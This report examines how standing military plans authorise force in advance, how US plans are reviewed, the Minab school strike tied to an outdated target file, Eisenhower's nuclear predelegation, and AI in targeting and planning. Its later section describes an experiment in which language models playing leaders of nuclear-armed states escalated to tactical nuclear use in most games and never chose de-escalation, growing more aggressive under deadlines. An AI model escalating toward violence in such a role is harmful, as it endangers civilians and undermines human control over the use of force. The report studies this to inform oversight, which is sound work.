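# Standing military plans that authorise AI-enabled force in advance: how they are made, reviewed and resist change

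## What a standing plan authorises and what it leaves to a later order

Armed forces make many of their decisions about force in advance. A standing plan is a military plan that is ready and in effect before the event it addresses. In peacetime, staff officers work out how they would defend an ally, reopen a sea lane or answer a missile attack, and they keep the plan on file with forces, routes and often targets already matched to one another. The standing plan with the best documented history is the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the US nuclear war plan from 1960 to 2003. AI-enabled systems now carry out part of what standing plans authorise. Software proposes targets to commanders, and some weapons can find and attack a target without a further human decision.

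How much a plan settles in advance depends on which steps remain between the plan and the use of force. In the US system, policy guidance comes first, followed by a contingency plan, an execute order, rules of engagement and finally the engagement criteria in the weapon itself. These steps overlap in practice. Vestner (2023), in *From Strategy to Orders*, notes that rules of engagement may appear inside an execute order, an operation plan or a standing directive. A hypothetical case helps to distinguish the steps. Suppose a US command has to keep a narrow strait open to merchant shipping, a hostile coastal state has minelayers and a flotilla of fast attack boats, and the command intends to use armed drones.

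### From guidance to the weapon's settings

The chain begins with policy guidance, in which political leaders tell the military what to plan for. In Washington, much of this guidance is drafted by the policy staff, mostly civilian officials who also review plans for the defence secretary. For the strait, the guidance might require a plan to keep the waterway open, with little warning and without strikes on the mainland. At that point the President and the defence secretary have set an aim and an outer limit but have not decided to fight. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, gives the equivalent direction. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the alliance's strategic military headquarters translates the Council's direction into tasks for the joint force commands, which guide the headquarters that write tactical plans.

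A combatant command, a US headquarters that plans and runs operations for a region or a function, turns the guidance into a contingency plan, a standing plan for a possible event. The Army War College's *Contingency Plans* describes four levels of detail for these plans. The least detailed is a commander's estimate, which sets out several courses of action and may be only a briefing. A base plan describes the concept of operations, the major forces and a timeline. A concept plan is an abbreviated operation plan that staff may have to expand or alter considerably before it can become an order. An operation plan, the most detailed, has all its annexes, identifies the specific forces and contains a schedule for moving them into the theatre.

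The command writes an operation plan for the strait. Its planners assign forty drones to two airfields in a friendly country, divide the water into patrol boxes, rank minelayers above attack boats as targets, and assume that merchant ships will have cleared the strait within two days of the first warning. Much is now fixed, but nobody yet has permission to fire. A contingency plan, however detailed, normally authorises nothing until someone with the authority puts it into effect.

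The execute order authorises the operation. In the United States, the President decides, and the defence secretary sends the order to the command through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. By then the President knows things that the planners could only assume, such as whether the mines are real, whether the country that owns the airfields consents, and whether the coastal state seems to be bluffing. The order may start the whole plan, one phase of it, or something the planners never considered. Some execute orders stay in force for years, however, so a unit may act on a decision made long before the crisis it faces.

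Rules of engagement are directives on when, against whom and how forces may use force. According to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a US Army handbook for military lawyers, they give deployed units the guidance of the President and the defence secretary, control the transition from peace to combat and help planners. They matter most where a commander may be unable to reach higher authority. They can also be stricter than the law, for instance by withholding a particular weapon to avoid escalation. Rules for a mission are often issued with the operation plan, but according to the handbook they may change often in the first days of an operation. In the strait, the rules let drone crews attack any vessel that is laying mines and forbid an attack within a kilometre of a merchant ship. The defence secretary has approved these rules and can change them overnight, but they leave open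 whether a given boat falls under them.

The last, technical step is to set the engagement criteria, the conditions under which a weapon or targeting system may fire on a target or nominate one. Vestner describes how rules of engagement can supply the framework that engineers program into an AI system: a geographical zone, a list of permitted tasks, time checks, targets that the system may or may not engage, and an instruction to flag unexpected events. For the strait, the drone unit loads the patrol boxes, profiles of three types of boat, a minimum recognition score and a six-hour limit. Neither the President's order nor the secretary's rules specifies the score, so somebody has to choose it. With a lower score, the drones miss fewer minelayers but attack more fishing boats. Nuclear planners used a comparable figure, the damage criterion, which is the required probability of destroying a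 given target, to work out how many weapons to assign to it.

### When permission comes before the crisis

Pre-authorisation is permission to use force that a superior gives before anyone knows the specific target or time. It occurs when the later decision is removed, passes to someone lower down, or becomes a formality.

The US standing rules of engagement, which took effect in June 2005, are one such permission and apply to all US operations abroad. Corn, in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, describes them as strategic guidance on the authority to use force. Under these rules a unit commander has the right and the obligation to respond to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, without a contingency plan or an execute order. Hostile intent means the threat of imminent force. According to *Rules of Engagement*, "imminent" need not mean immediate, and personnel at any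 level may make the judgement. A US destroyer under attack in the strait can therefore fire back, and the drones overhead can help it, because the defence of a unit extends to other US forces nearby. The destroyer needs further authority to defend a foreign tanker alongside, because only the President or the defence secretary may authorise the defence of foreign nationals and their property. A plan to keep the strait open would be of little use without that authority, so the command will want it early. If the secretary grants it in peacetime, he or she will have made in advance a decision that would otherwise wait until the day of the crisis.

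Declaring a force hostile goes further, because US units may then attack its members whatever they are doing, unless they are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. In the handbook's terms, the basis for an attack shifts from conduct to status. This matters a good deal for automated weapons, because comparing a hull with a profile is much easier to reduce to software settings than judging from a crew's behaviour and its context whether they are about to attack. Once the secretary has declared the flotilla hostile, the drones mostly have to recognise its boats. If they also fire without an operator's approval, nobody has to consider after the declaration whether a particular boat should be a target.

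Predelegation is a form of pre-authorisation in which a superior gives a subordinate the decision to use force. The defence secretary might expect the coastal state to jam communications, and so authorise the commander at the strait to start the drone phase once minelaying is confirmed. Someone still decides on the day, but it is the commander, who has a narrower view of the crisis than the defence secretary.

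A default in the US rules has a similar effect without any explicit grant of authority. *Rules of Engagement* describes two groups of supplemental measures, which commanders use to adapt the standing rules to a mission. Measures reserved to the President, the defence secretary or the combatant commander are generally permissive, meaning that a weapon or tactic is restricted until one of them approves its use. Measures left to subordinate commanders can only restrict, and if nobody has imposed a restriction, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic without asking first. Commanders would therefore seem to have permission to use new targeting software unless a rule restricts it or someone senior has reserved the decision.

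A later order that is only a formality is the hardest kind to detect from outside. A drone operator who has eight seconds to accept or reject each boat on the screen, and who accepts every one, has on paper authorised every attack. Whether the operator has decided anything depends on how much time, information and freedom to refuse they had. The same doubt can arise about a President who receives one worked-out option and a few minutes to consider it.

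### Where AI enters

The systems involved are mainly of two kinds. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action for a human to approve. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, place both kinds in a targeting cycle that runs from setting goals, through identifying targets and carrying out the mission, to assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only during the mission, while decision support is used across most of the cycle. Its reported uses include drawing up target lists from patterns in people's behaviour. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations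 to alert operators when a person already chosen as a target reaches a given place.

Blanchard and Bruun describe an autonomous weapon as carrying out a general decision that people made earlier and applying it to a specific target during the attack. The commander at the strait chose minelayers in certain patrol boxes as targets, and the drone selects the individual vessel. If the drone mistakes a fishing boat for a minelayer, it attacks the boat unless something stops it. The same mistake in a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it. The need for a person to act is a safeguard, but a weaker one than it looks, because people tend to trust the output of automated systems over their own reasoning.

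The two can also be the same machine. The US Patriot air defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target the system selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages it independently. The strait drones could also have both modes, with a single setting to switch between them. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's function may depend more on its configuration, rules of engagement and operational command than on its intrinsic properties. A contingency plan that provides for "armed drones" therefore omits the important point unless it also specifies the mode and who may change it.

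AI can enter much earlier, when staff write the plan. Vestner expected AI to affect planning more than any other military activity in the short to medium term, because planning is slow and staff have time to explore only a few options. He cites a US Army program that takes a rough sketch of goals, actions and sequence, builds a detailed course of action from it and tests whether it is feasible. Vestner doubts that such systems will make the decisions themselves, but he thinks the line between planning and deciding blurs when commanders can no longer retrace how the software reached its proposals, or receive so many that they need more software to sort them. A standing plan at least leaves time to check the work, though an unchecked assumption can also stay in the plan for years.

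### What a review can test

Officials who say they have reviewed a plan may mean different things. Lawyers ask whether its targets and rules comply with the law of armed conflict and with domestic law. Policy staff may ask whether it serves the aims in the guidance, or whether its assumptions still hold. Engineers test whether the equipment performs as the planners expect. The strait plan could pass some checks and fail others. Its rules may be lawful while its two-day estimate for merchant traffic is badly wrong, and a drone that recognises nearly every minelayer in trials may still be the wrong weapon to use if sinking one would widen the war. Under Directive 3000.09, US policy requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. This senior review concerns the weapon itself, which a command may later write into a plan.

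A plan can be reviewed without being changed. It is entrenched if it stays in force because changing it is hard, whatever its merit. Age is poor evidence of entrenchment, since sound plans last too. The standing rules of 2005 replaced editions of 1994 and 2000, and were still current when *Rules of Engagement* appeared in 2020. Corn has argued in print for recalibrating their provisions on the use of force. Fifteen years in force and published criticism would be expected if the rules were entrenched, but also if commanders simply found them good enough.

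A better test of entrenchment is whether the responsible staff kept a plan after the reasons for it had failed. Applying it means identifying the reason the planners relied on, showing when it stopped being true and that the staff could have known, and then finding a later occasion when they kept the plan without a new reason that supports it. Suppose an exercise shows that merchant ships need nine days to clear the strait, contrary to what the planners assumed. The plan is entrenched if the command keeps its patrol boxes because the basing agreement, the crews' training and the software all fit the old layout, but not if it redraws them. The case is harder to judge if the command keeps the boxes and now says that their real value is deterrence. That may be true, and it is easier to believe if the planners wrote it down before the exercise.

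The test can miss a plan that is sound but almost impossible to change, and nobody will notice the problem until the reasons for the plan no longer hold. The test also needs to be applied at each step of the chain, because the defence secretary can withdraw guidance in an afternoon while a recognition score chosen under that guidance remains in the drones. NATO's planning policy at least treats cancelling a plan as a separate step, alongside reviewing and revising it.

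Applying the test requires documents, and most of the public ones are American and only partly declassified. *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2005) contains the rules, and a private online archive holds a copy with its Secret markings. The Army handbook reprints the unclassified portions but omits the appendix on who may declare a force hostile, so readers learn what such a declaration permits but not who can make it. The document that directs US commands to write particular contingency plans is also classified. NATO publishes its planning doctrine, which describes how staffs should plan but contains no plans. Less is public elsewhere. Vestner found in 2023 that states had not publicly communicated how they used, or intended to use, AI for military strategy, and that Russia had published no policy on military AI. Commands do not normally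 publish current contingency plans or their engagement criteria, so the fullest evidence on how plans fare under review comes from nuclear plans that are decades old.

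## How military plans are written, approved and kept up to date

The plans are secret, but in the United States the procedure for reviewing them is public. The Department of Defense's *Plan Review and Approval Process* (2020), an instruction that Mark Esper approved as defence secretary, sets out who drafts a contingency plan, who comments on it and who approves it. The strait plan would go through all these steps before it was filed. The rules for keeping it current afterwards are looser.

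### From the President's guidance to a command's draft

The cycle starts with a classified document, the Contingency Planning Guidance. The under secretary of defense for policy prepares a new edition at least every two years, and the secretary and then the President approve it. It ranks the plans that commands must write and sets out the end-states they should aim for, the strategic assumptions they should make, including the role of allies, and the forces they may count on. For the strait, the guidance might allow the command to count on a friendly neighbour's airfields but not on a second aircraft carrier, because another plan has priority for that ship.

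The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then turns the guidance into tasks in a document long known as the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan and called the Joint Strategic Campaign Plan in newer doctrine. It assigns plans to specific commands and sets how detailed each plan must be. The Chairman also gives the secretary an independent assessment of military risk and recommends whether to approve each plan, so the secretary hears from the military as well as the policy staff.

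At the combatant command, planning officers work out what the guidance requires, outline several courses of action, test each against the enemy's likely responses and compare the results. The commander picks one, and the staff write it up with its annexes. When the planners lack a fact they need, they use an assumption instead. For example, the two days that merchant ships are supposed to need to clear the strait may have begun as one officer's estimate, but by the time the plan is finished, the patrol boxes, the fuel and the crews' schedules all depend on it.

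### What reviewers see, and when

The secretary reviews a plan while it is still being written, in meetings that officers have long called in-progress reviews. The 2020 instruction arranges these reviews in three steps, each with at least one meeting or exchange of papers. Policy officials at two lower levels hold their own reviews before the secretary's.

In the first step, mission analysis, the secretary and the command agree on the problem, the threat, the assumptions and what would count as success, before anyone settles on a course of action. In the second step, concept approval, the command describes the courses of action it considered and the one it proposes, including its timeline, forces and risks and the decisions it would need from the President and the secretary. The secretary must judge whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether the proposed course would solve the strategic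 problem if it worked. The last step, plan approval, covers escalation, readiness, transport under enemy attack and conflicts with other commands' plans. The under secretary then recommends approval, approval subject to changes, or more guidance before the plan comes back.

A review of this kind depends heavily on whether the policy staff read the plan or only slides about it. The rules require commands to send them the plan through the Chairman, along with "available supporting data and analysis" and any portions that belong to special access programmes, which restrict access to especially secret capabilities. The policy staff must hold the clearances to read those portions, and the Department of Defense wants independent analysis by civilian officials to inform the process.

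The secretary decides, however, whether a review takes the form of a briefing, a video conference or written correspondence, and the instruction does not set the step at which the full text must be provided. It could hardly require the full text early, because most annexes are not written until the secretary has accepted the concept. Policy staff are therefore likely to depend on briefings while a plan is still easy to change. By the time they can read the annexes, the main choices have been made. In the strait plan, the drones' firing mode and recognition score would be in an annex, or in a lower-level technical document that no reviewer at this level has asked for.

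The instruction also lists what the under secretary should check before recommending a plan, including agreement with national guidance, acceptable risk, approved assumptions, the basis for the threat, fit with other plans and transport to move the forces. The list does not include the accuracy of individual target files, though reviewers may add other checks.

### The law behind civilian review

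Two sections of Title 10, the part of US law that governs the armed forces, give civilians a role in contingency planning. Section 113(g) is the basis for the defense secretary's written guidance on preparing and reviewing contingency plans. Section 134, *Under Secretary of Defense for Policy*, covers the official who does most of this work.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* traces the role of the under secretary of defense for policy in contingency planning to the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganised the department partly to strengthen civilian authority. Until 2018 the under secretary's duty was to assist the secretary in preparing guidance for contingency plans and "in reviewing such plans". In August 2018 Congress made the under secretary responsible for developing policy guidance for the preparation of campaign and contingency plans, "and for the review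 of such plans". The new wording gives the under secretary more authority, but its last phrase could mean responsibility for reviewing plans or only for writing guidance on how to review them. In practice, the 2020 instruction resolves this by putting the under secretary in charge of the reviews. An amendment of December 2024 added to the under secretary's duties strategic policy guidance in support of the President's nuclear employment guidance.

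A legal role does not guarantee influence. In November 2018, three months after Congress rewrote section 134, the National Defense Strategy Commission published *Providing for the Common Defense*. Eric Edelman, a former under secretary for policy, and Gary Roughead, a retired admiral, chaired the bipartisan panel, which Congress had set up. Its members were troubled that civilian voices were relatively muted on central questions of defence policy, which they thought undermined civilian control. They wanted civilians to use their legal powers, particularly over how the department distributes forces. Their finding is the judgement of experienced insiders about the department as a whole, and it does not show how hard policy staff pressed a command on any one plan.

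The instruction, which called for independent civilian analysis, came two years later. In 2024 the Congressional Research Service still described the policy office as having a key role in preserving civilian control, but that describes the office's mandate more than its influence. Officials must record in memoranda who attended each review with the secretary and what the secretary decided. These memoranda would be better evidence because they would show how often a review changed a plan, but they contain plan information, which the department restricts to people who produce, approve or carry out the plans.

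Recent reporting suggests access has narrowed, at least within the military. In a July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites sources who said the Pentagon and Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, had restricted planning details that the services used to share widely. The complaint concerned officers in other parts of the armed forces, so it does not establish what the policy staff could see.

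### How a plan ages between reviews

The instruction requires the secretary to review global campaign plans, which organise activity against the country's main rivals, every year, but sets no such interval for contingency plans. Policy officials propose a twelve-month schedule of reviews, and the secretary decides which plans to review and when. Between reviews, the combatant commander must report in writing any new condition that makes a plan much riskier or undermines its feasibility. This works only if someone at the command notices the change and connects it with the plan. Congress imposed a firmer check on the national defence strategy. Under section 113 of the U.S. Code, the secretary must tell the defence committees in February of any year without a new strategy whether changed assumptions require a revision.

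A plan's assumptions can become false without any change to its text. The neighbour that was going to lend two airfields may elect a government that refuses. Policy staff can at least see that change, because they follow the neighbour's politics anyway. An error in the two-day estimate for merchant traffic is more likely to go unnoticed, because shipping patterns shift gradually and no official in Washington has a reason to compare them with a planning table.

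Force lists go out of date faster. A drone squadron in the strait plan may also appear in a plan for another region, or may have changed aircraft since the staff wrote the transport schedule. Commands update these lists often because the errors are easy to find, such as when a message to a disbanded unit gets no reply. Software changes are harder to notice. If the squadron installs a new recognition model but keeps the old minimum score, it may get more false matches even though the force list has not changed.

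Target files are the largest body of material. An entry typically records a location, what analysts believe is there and why it matters. A command can hold thousands of entries for one country. Most describe buildings, and because a building stays where it is, an old entry looks as reliable as a new one even though the building's use may have changed completely since the entry was written.

### The strike on the school at Minab

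On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the country's south. Within two weeks, The Washington Post (2026) reported that an initial US investigation pointed to American forces and that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. The New York Times reported the same day that the military may have used outdated targeting data. Later reporting by CNN and Bloomberg supports this and explains how the data error arose. These accounts rely mostly on unnamed officials, and by mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not published its own report.

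The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013 and, by 2016, a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Images from 2018 show bright paint and a football field. In 2019 a US analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which cites Bloomberg's investigation. The main database continued to list the site as a Guard Corps facility. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that analysts looked at the building again in later years but did not correct the entry.

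Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had begun to update it, starting with mobile and higher-threat targets and leaving fixed sites for later, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which summarises CNN's reporting. That order makes sense if the danger is a missile launcher that has moved, but it leaves buildings whose use has changed until last.

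The targeting software contained warnings that records were out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said senior commanders set these warnings aside for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm, which might have pressed for further checks, had shrunk from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News notes that the command later refilled a few posts.

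AI contributed to this, but less directly than some headlines suggested. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a platform from the company Palantir that combines more than 150 data sources. Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff trusted it too much and expected it to catch old or contradictory intelligence. Nobody seems to have assigned Maven that task. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned.

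In September, a UN fact-finding mission reached the harsher conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident, as Anzalone (2026) describes in *UN Report*. Amnesty International also found that guided weapons had struck the school building directly, along with 12 structures in the compound. Both findings are compatible with an outdated file. If the database listed the school as part of the base, the missiles would have hit the building that planners had chosen.

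The death toll varies by source. Iranian officials in Geneva put it at 168 children, according to Reuters (2026), and a member of the UN mission said in March that credible reports supported their figure. Iranian state media added 14 adults, for a total of 182. Michigan Public (2026), carrying a report by the US broadcaster NPR, gave at least 165 civilians. In early April the prosecutor in Minab announced a lower final count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Amnesty International also gave 156. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, gives Bloomberg's figure as more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The April count is the easiest to check because it is broken down by victim, and an Iranian prosecutor had no obvious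 reason to make it too low.

None of these accounts establishes that the school was a target in a standing plan that the secretary had reviewed. Commanders may have drawn up the list shortly before the war from records that analysts had kept for years. Minab is therefore good evidence about how target files age, but weak evidence about how the policy staff work, since they could have approved every assumption in a war plan without opening the entry for one building. The entry nearly meets the test of entrenchment, because the reason for listing the building no longer held by 2016, an analyst had seen signs of this by 2019, and others later left the entry unchanged. Yet correcting one record would have been easy. It was harder to check thousands of them across systems that did not exchange notes.

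The correction was slow too. The military normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three phases, but by early July it had not ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said Central Command had also restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them. A US official disputed the criticism and told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase. Members of Congress have since demanded the findings.

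### When software drafts the options

Several US projects aim to make planning faster. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a planning system intended first for the commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Anduril and Microsoft are partners. The system is designed to combine language models, simulations and wargames played by software agents, so that staff can draft and test a course of action in one place. The contract announcement contained no test results.

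The Air Force has published results from a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Developers brought their software to an Air Force battle laboratory in Nevada, where crews worked on tactical problems with and without it. In one experiment, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated thirty times as many options as crews working alone. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In another experiment, crews without software took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable, compared with 97 per cent of the best program's options.

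The 97 per cent is the best program's score, not the average, and the Air Force both ran the tests and announced the results. Robert Claude, a Space Force general, said that in one trial the software produced options faster, but not all of them were viable. The tasks were also much narrower than a contingency plan. Experts can judge within minutes whether an aircraft has the fuel and weapons to reach a target, but nobody can score in the same way whether the coastal state would back down after losing its minelayers.

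In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, which would extend automation further. Its January 2026 AI strategy had already described a project of this kind, ranging from campaign planning to the execution of strikes. Linking planning to strikes could shorten the time between an approved concept and a list of targets, leaving people less time to notice errors such as a school on the list.

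Reviewers cannot read every option. At the rate in the DASH experiment, each problem yields about 300 options an hour, and an official who spent one minute on each would need five hours to read them. Policy staff do not have to read them all, because a command brings only a few to the secretary, but with so many candidates the rule for discarding the rest becomes the important choice. If the software for the strait ranks options by minelayers sunk per day, people may never see a slower option that avoids strikes near the mainland. At concept approval, the command must describe the courses of action it considered. For a plan drafted with AI, that description would need to include the ranking rule and a sample of the options the software rejected.

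Escalation is harder to check, and an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London gives some reason for caution. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he set three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as leaders of nuclear-armed states. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Over 21 games and 329 turns, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. The models had eight ways to de-escalate, from a minor concession to surrender, and never chose any of them. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

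Twenty-one games among three models are a small sample, and a model told to play a national leader in a crisis may behave differently from one that drafts options for a staff. Still, a model that looked cautious without a deadline became aggressive when given one, a change that a user might consider minor. A reviewer who had tested the planning software only without time pressure could therefore misjudge what it would propose in a crisis.

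The same kind of software could help reviewers, starting with old target files. Some targeting experts hope it will automatically compare these files with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. The Decoder presents the Pentagon's agentic AI initiative as a move in this direction. Since Minab, Palantir has developed tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag information that could disqualify it. Similar tools could search a plan for every paragraph that depends on the two-day estimate, or list the units that two commands both expect to use. This work requires patience more than judgement, and policy staff have few people to do it.

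Commanders at Minab had warnings and went ahead, so more warnings would not have been enough. A warning is harder to ignore if the strike cannot proceed until a named officer has answered it, though under pressure that answer can also become a formality. The DASH experiments measured how quickly crews and software produced options. Researchers could test review by planting known faults in old plans, such as a closed airfield or a converted barracks, and counting how many the policy staff found with and without the software in the time they normally have.

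## How authority to fire is given in advance to commanders and machines

In the strait plan, the President has to send an execute order before the drones may attack, but some permissions to use force need no such order. A President can authorise commanders in advance to make the decision if an attack cuts them off from him. A ship's crew can build the decision into a weapon's settings, and a headquarters can approve a class of people as targets and let software work out who belongs to it. The best documented of these permissions are the nuclear instructions that Dwight Eisenhower approved in the late 1950s, because researchers have spent decades getting the papers declassified.

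### Eisenhower's instructions

In April 1956 Eisenhower gave his first, narrow authorisation, which let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft. The armed forces wrote this into their procedures that December. In May 1957 he approved a wider authorisation. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, by the head of the National Security Council staff, lists what was new in it, including coverage of attacks from the sea and on US forces abroad.

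Officials at the State and Defense Departments then took more than two years to turn these principles into instructions for individual commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, and of the Atlantic and European commands. Eisenhower approved the instructions in late 1959, and revisions continued until May 1960. Burr (2001) published them in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* for the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University.

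How much a commander could decide alone depended on the target. According to a National Security Archive commentary on later releases, senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the President only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers or a submarine about to launch missiles at the United States. Eisenhower considered this "a very much less serious matter" than strikes near civilians. In other cases, the commander had to make every effort to reach the President or his successor, as far as the survival of his command allowed. If Soviet strategic forces had struck the United States and the head of Strategic Air Command could reach nobody, he was to order an attack on the Soviet Union. If Soviet forces attacked US troops overseas, the commander there could use nuclear weapons against the attackers but could not automatically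 strike Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.

To keep a border skirmish from starting a nuclear war, the drafters listed the events that would allow commanders to use nuclear weapons. The list included a submarine launching missiles at the United States, a missile or bomber attack on a "major U.S. force", and a major assault on an area that such a force occupied. But Burr points out that the drafters mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Warsaw Pact armies had overrun US troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the US commander in Europe could himself have ordered the first use of nuclear weapons.

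Eisenhower also insisted that a commander know "in fact" that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred before retaliating for one. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, shows how the drafters of one set of instructions tried to ensure this. The Atlantic commander had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and try them all. He could assume that an attack had occurred only after establishing that communication was impossible. The instructions therefore treated silence as evidence of an attack, although equipment failure can also cause silence. Censors have removed whole pages of the document, so there may have been further checks.

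Other limits applied once a commander had decided to fire. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Draft) summarises a February 1957 version that limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed and required them to report immediately to the President. Under the final instructions, the authority lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the President or his successor. The Atlantic commander also had to warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, a precaution that was impossible with missiles.

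Eisenhower made many of these changes himself. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". That December he insisted that the senior commanders get his specific approval before passing their authority down, for instance to the general commanding an army in Germany. In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy defence secretary, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the instructions.

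His ban on passing authority down may not have held everywhere. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for the RAND Corporation, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, had given similar authority to officers below him. Felt's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of most days, and ships and bases in the western Pacific regularly lost contact with Hawaii. This is one analyst's account, though he had unusual access. Loss of contact was one of the conditions officials had written for the aftermath of an attack, and if Ellsberg was right, poor radio reception routinely caused it.

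### Who was allowed to know

John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, expected the instructions to leak to allied governments. He feared that allies would then restrict the use of nuclear weapons from their soil, or even try to expel US forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

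The secrecy soon became useful in domestic politics as well. During the 1964 election campaign the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about predelegation, and President Lyndon Johnson denied that any such authority existed, although he had approved an updated version of it six months earlier. On 22 September his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

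Scholars first published references to the instructions in the early 1980s. The Defense Department took nearly two more decades to release details, and even in 2001 it apparently objected to releasing the instructions in full because some passages related to war plans still in effect. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that officials barred discussion of the instructions even in top secret studies of vulnerable communications.

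Secrecy weakens one of the arguments for the policy. An enemy has less reason to try to win by killing the President if he knows that commanders can retaliate without the President's order. If their permission is secret, he can at most suspect this. The instructions could still have made retaliation possible after a strike on Washington, but how far they discouraged such a strike depends on what Soviet leaders guessed about them.

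### How Kennedy and Johnson inherited them

In January 1961, ten days after John Kennedy took office, Bundy warned him that a subordinate commander facing substantial Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the President. Kennedy let the instructions that allowed this stand, and they remained in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

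Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, came to doubt them. In January 1963 he told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the President should decide on a response. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve an updated version, code-named Furtherance. He added one observation, which censors have removed. Johnson understood the text to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's and approved it.

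The chain of people commanders had to try to reach was unclear. Notes of Johnson's briefing on 4 March listed the Vice President as next in line, followed by McNamara. But the country had no Vice President at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House was next.

The instructions were also broader than the nuclear war plan, the SIOP. By late 1962 the President could order strikes under the SIOP that spared China. In March 1964, however, the director of the Joint Staff confirmed that "Sino-Soviet" in the predelegation instructions covered every country in both blocs except Yugoslavia (National Security Archive, 2018). Commanders who had lost contact with the President would therefore have had less freedom than he did to spare China, and could have attacked it in response to a Soviet strike in which it had played no part.

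In October 1968 Clark Clifford, by then defence secretary, proposed three changes to this arrangement. Commanders could respond against either country instead of both, they could make a limited response to a small or accidental attack, and they would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." Every member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed, and Johnson approved the revision the next day. The Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* prints Rostow's remark but omits the three changes, so for years readers could not tell what he was calling dangerous.

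The China case comes close to meeting the test of entrenchment. The reason for treating the two countries as one enemy had weakened badly by 1964, and officials had already allowed for the split in the war plan, yet they still confirmed the old wording. But the change was easy once Clifford proposed it. He wrote his memorandum on 25 September, Johnson approved the revision on 15 October, and no one at the meeting defended the earlier version. Neglect explains the delay better than resistance does, and neglect is likely when so few people are allowed to read a document.

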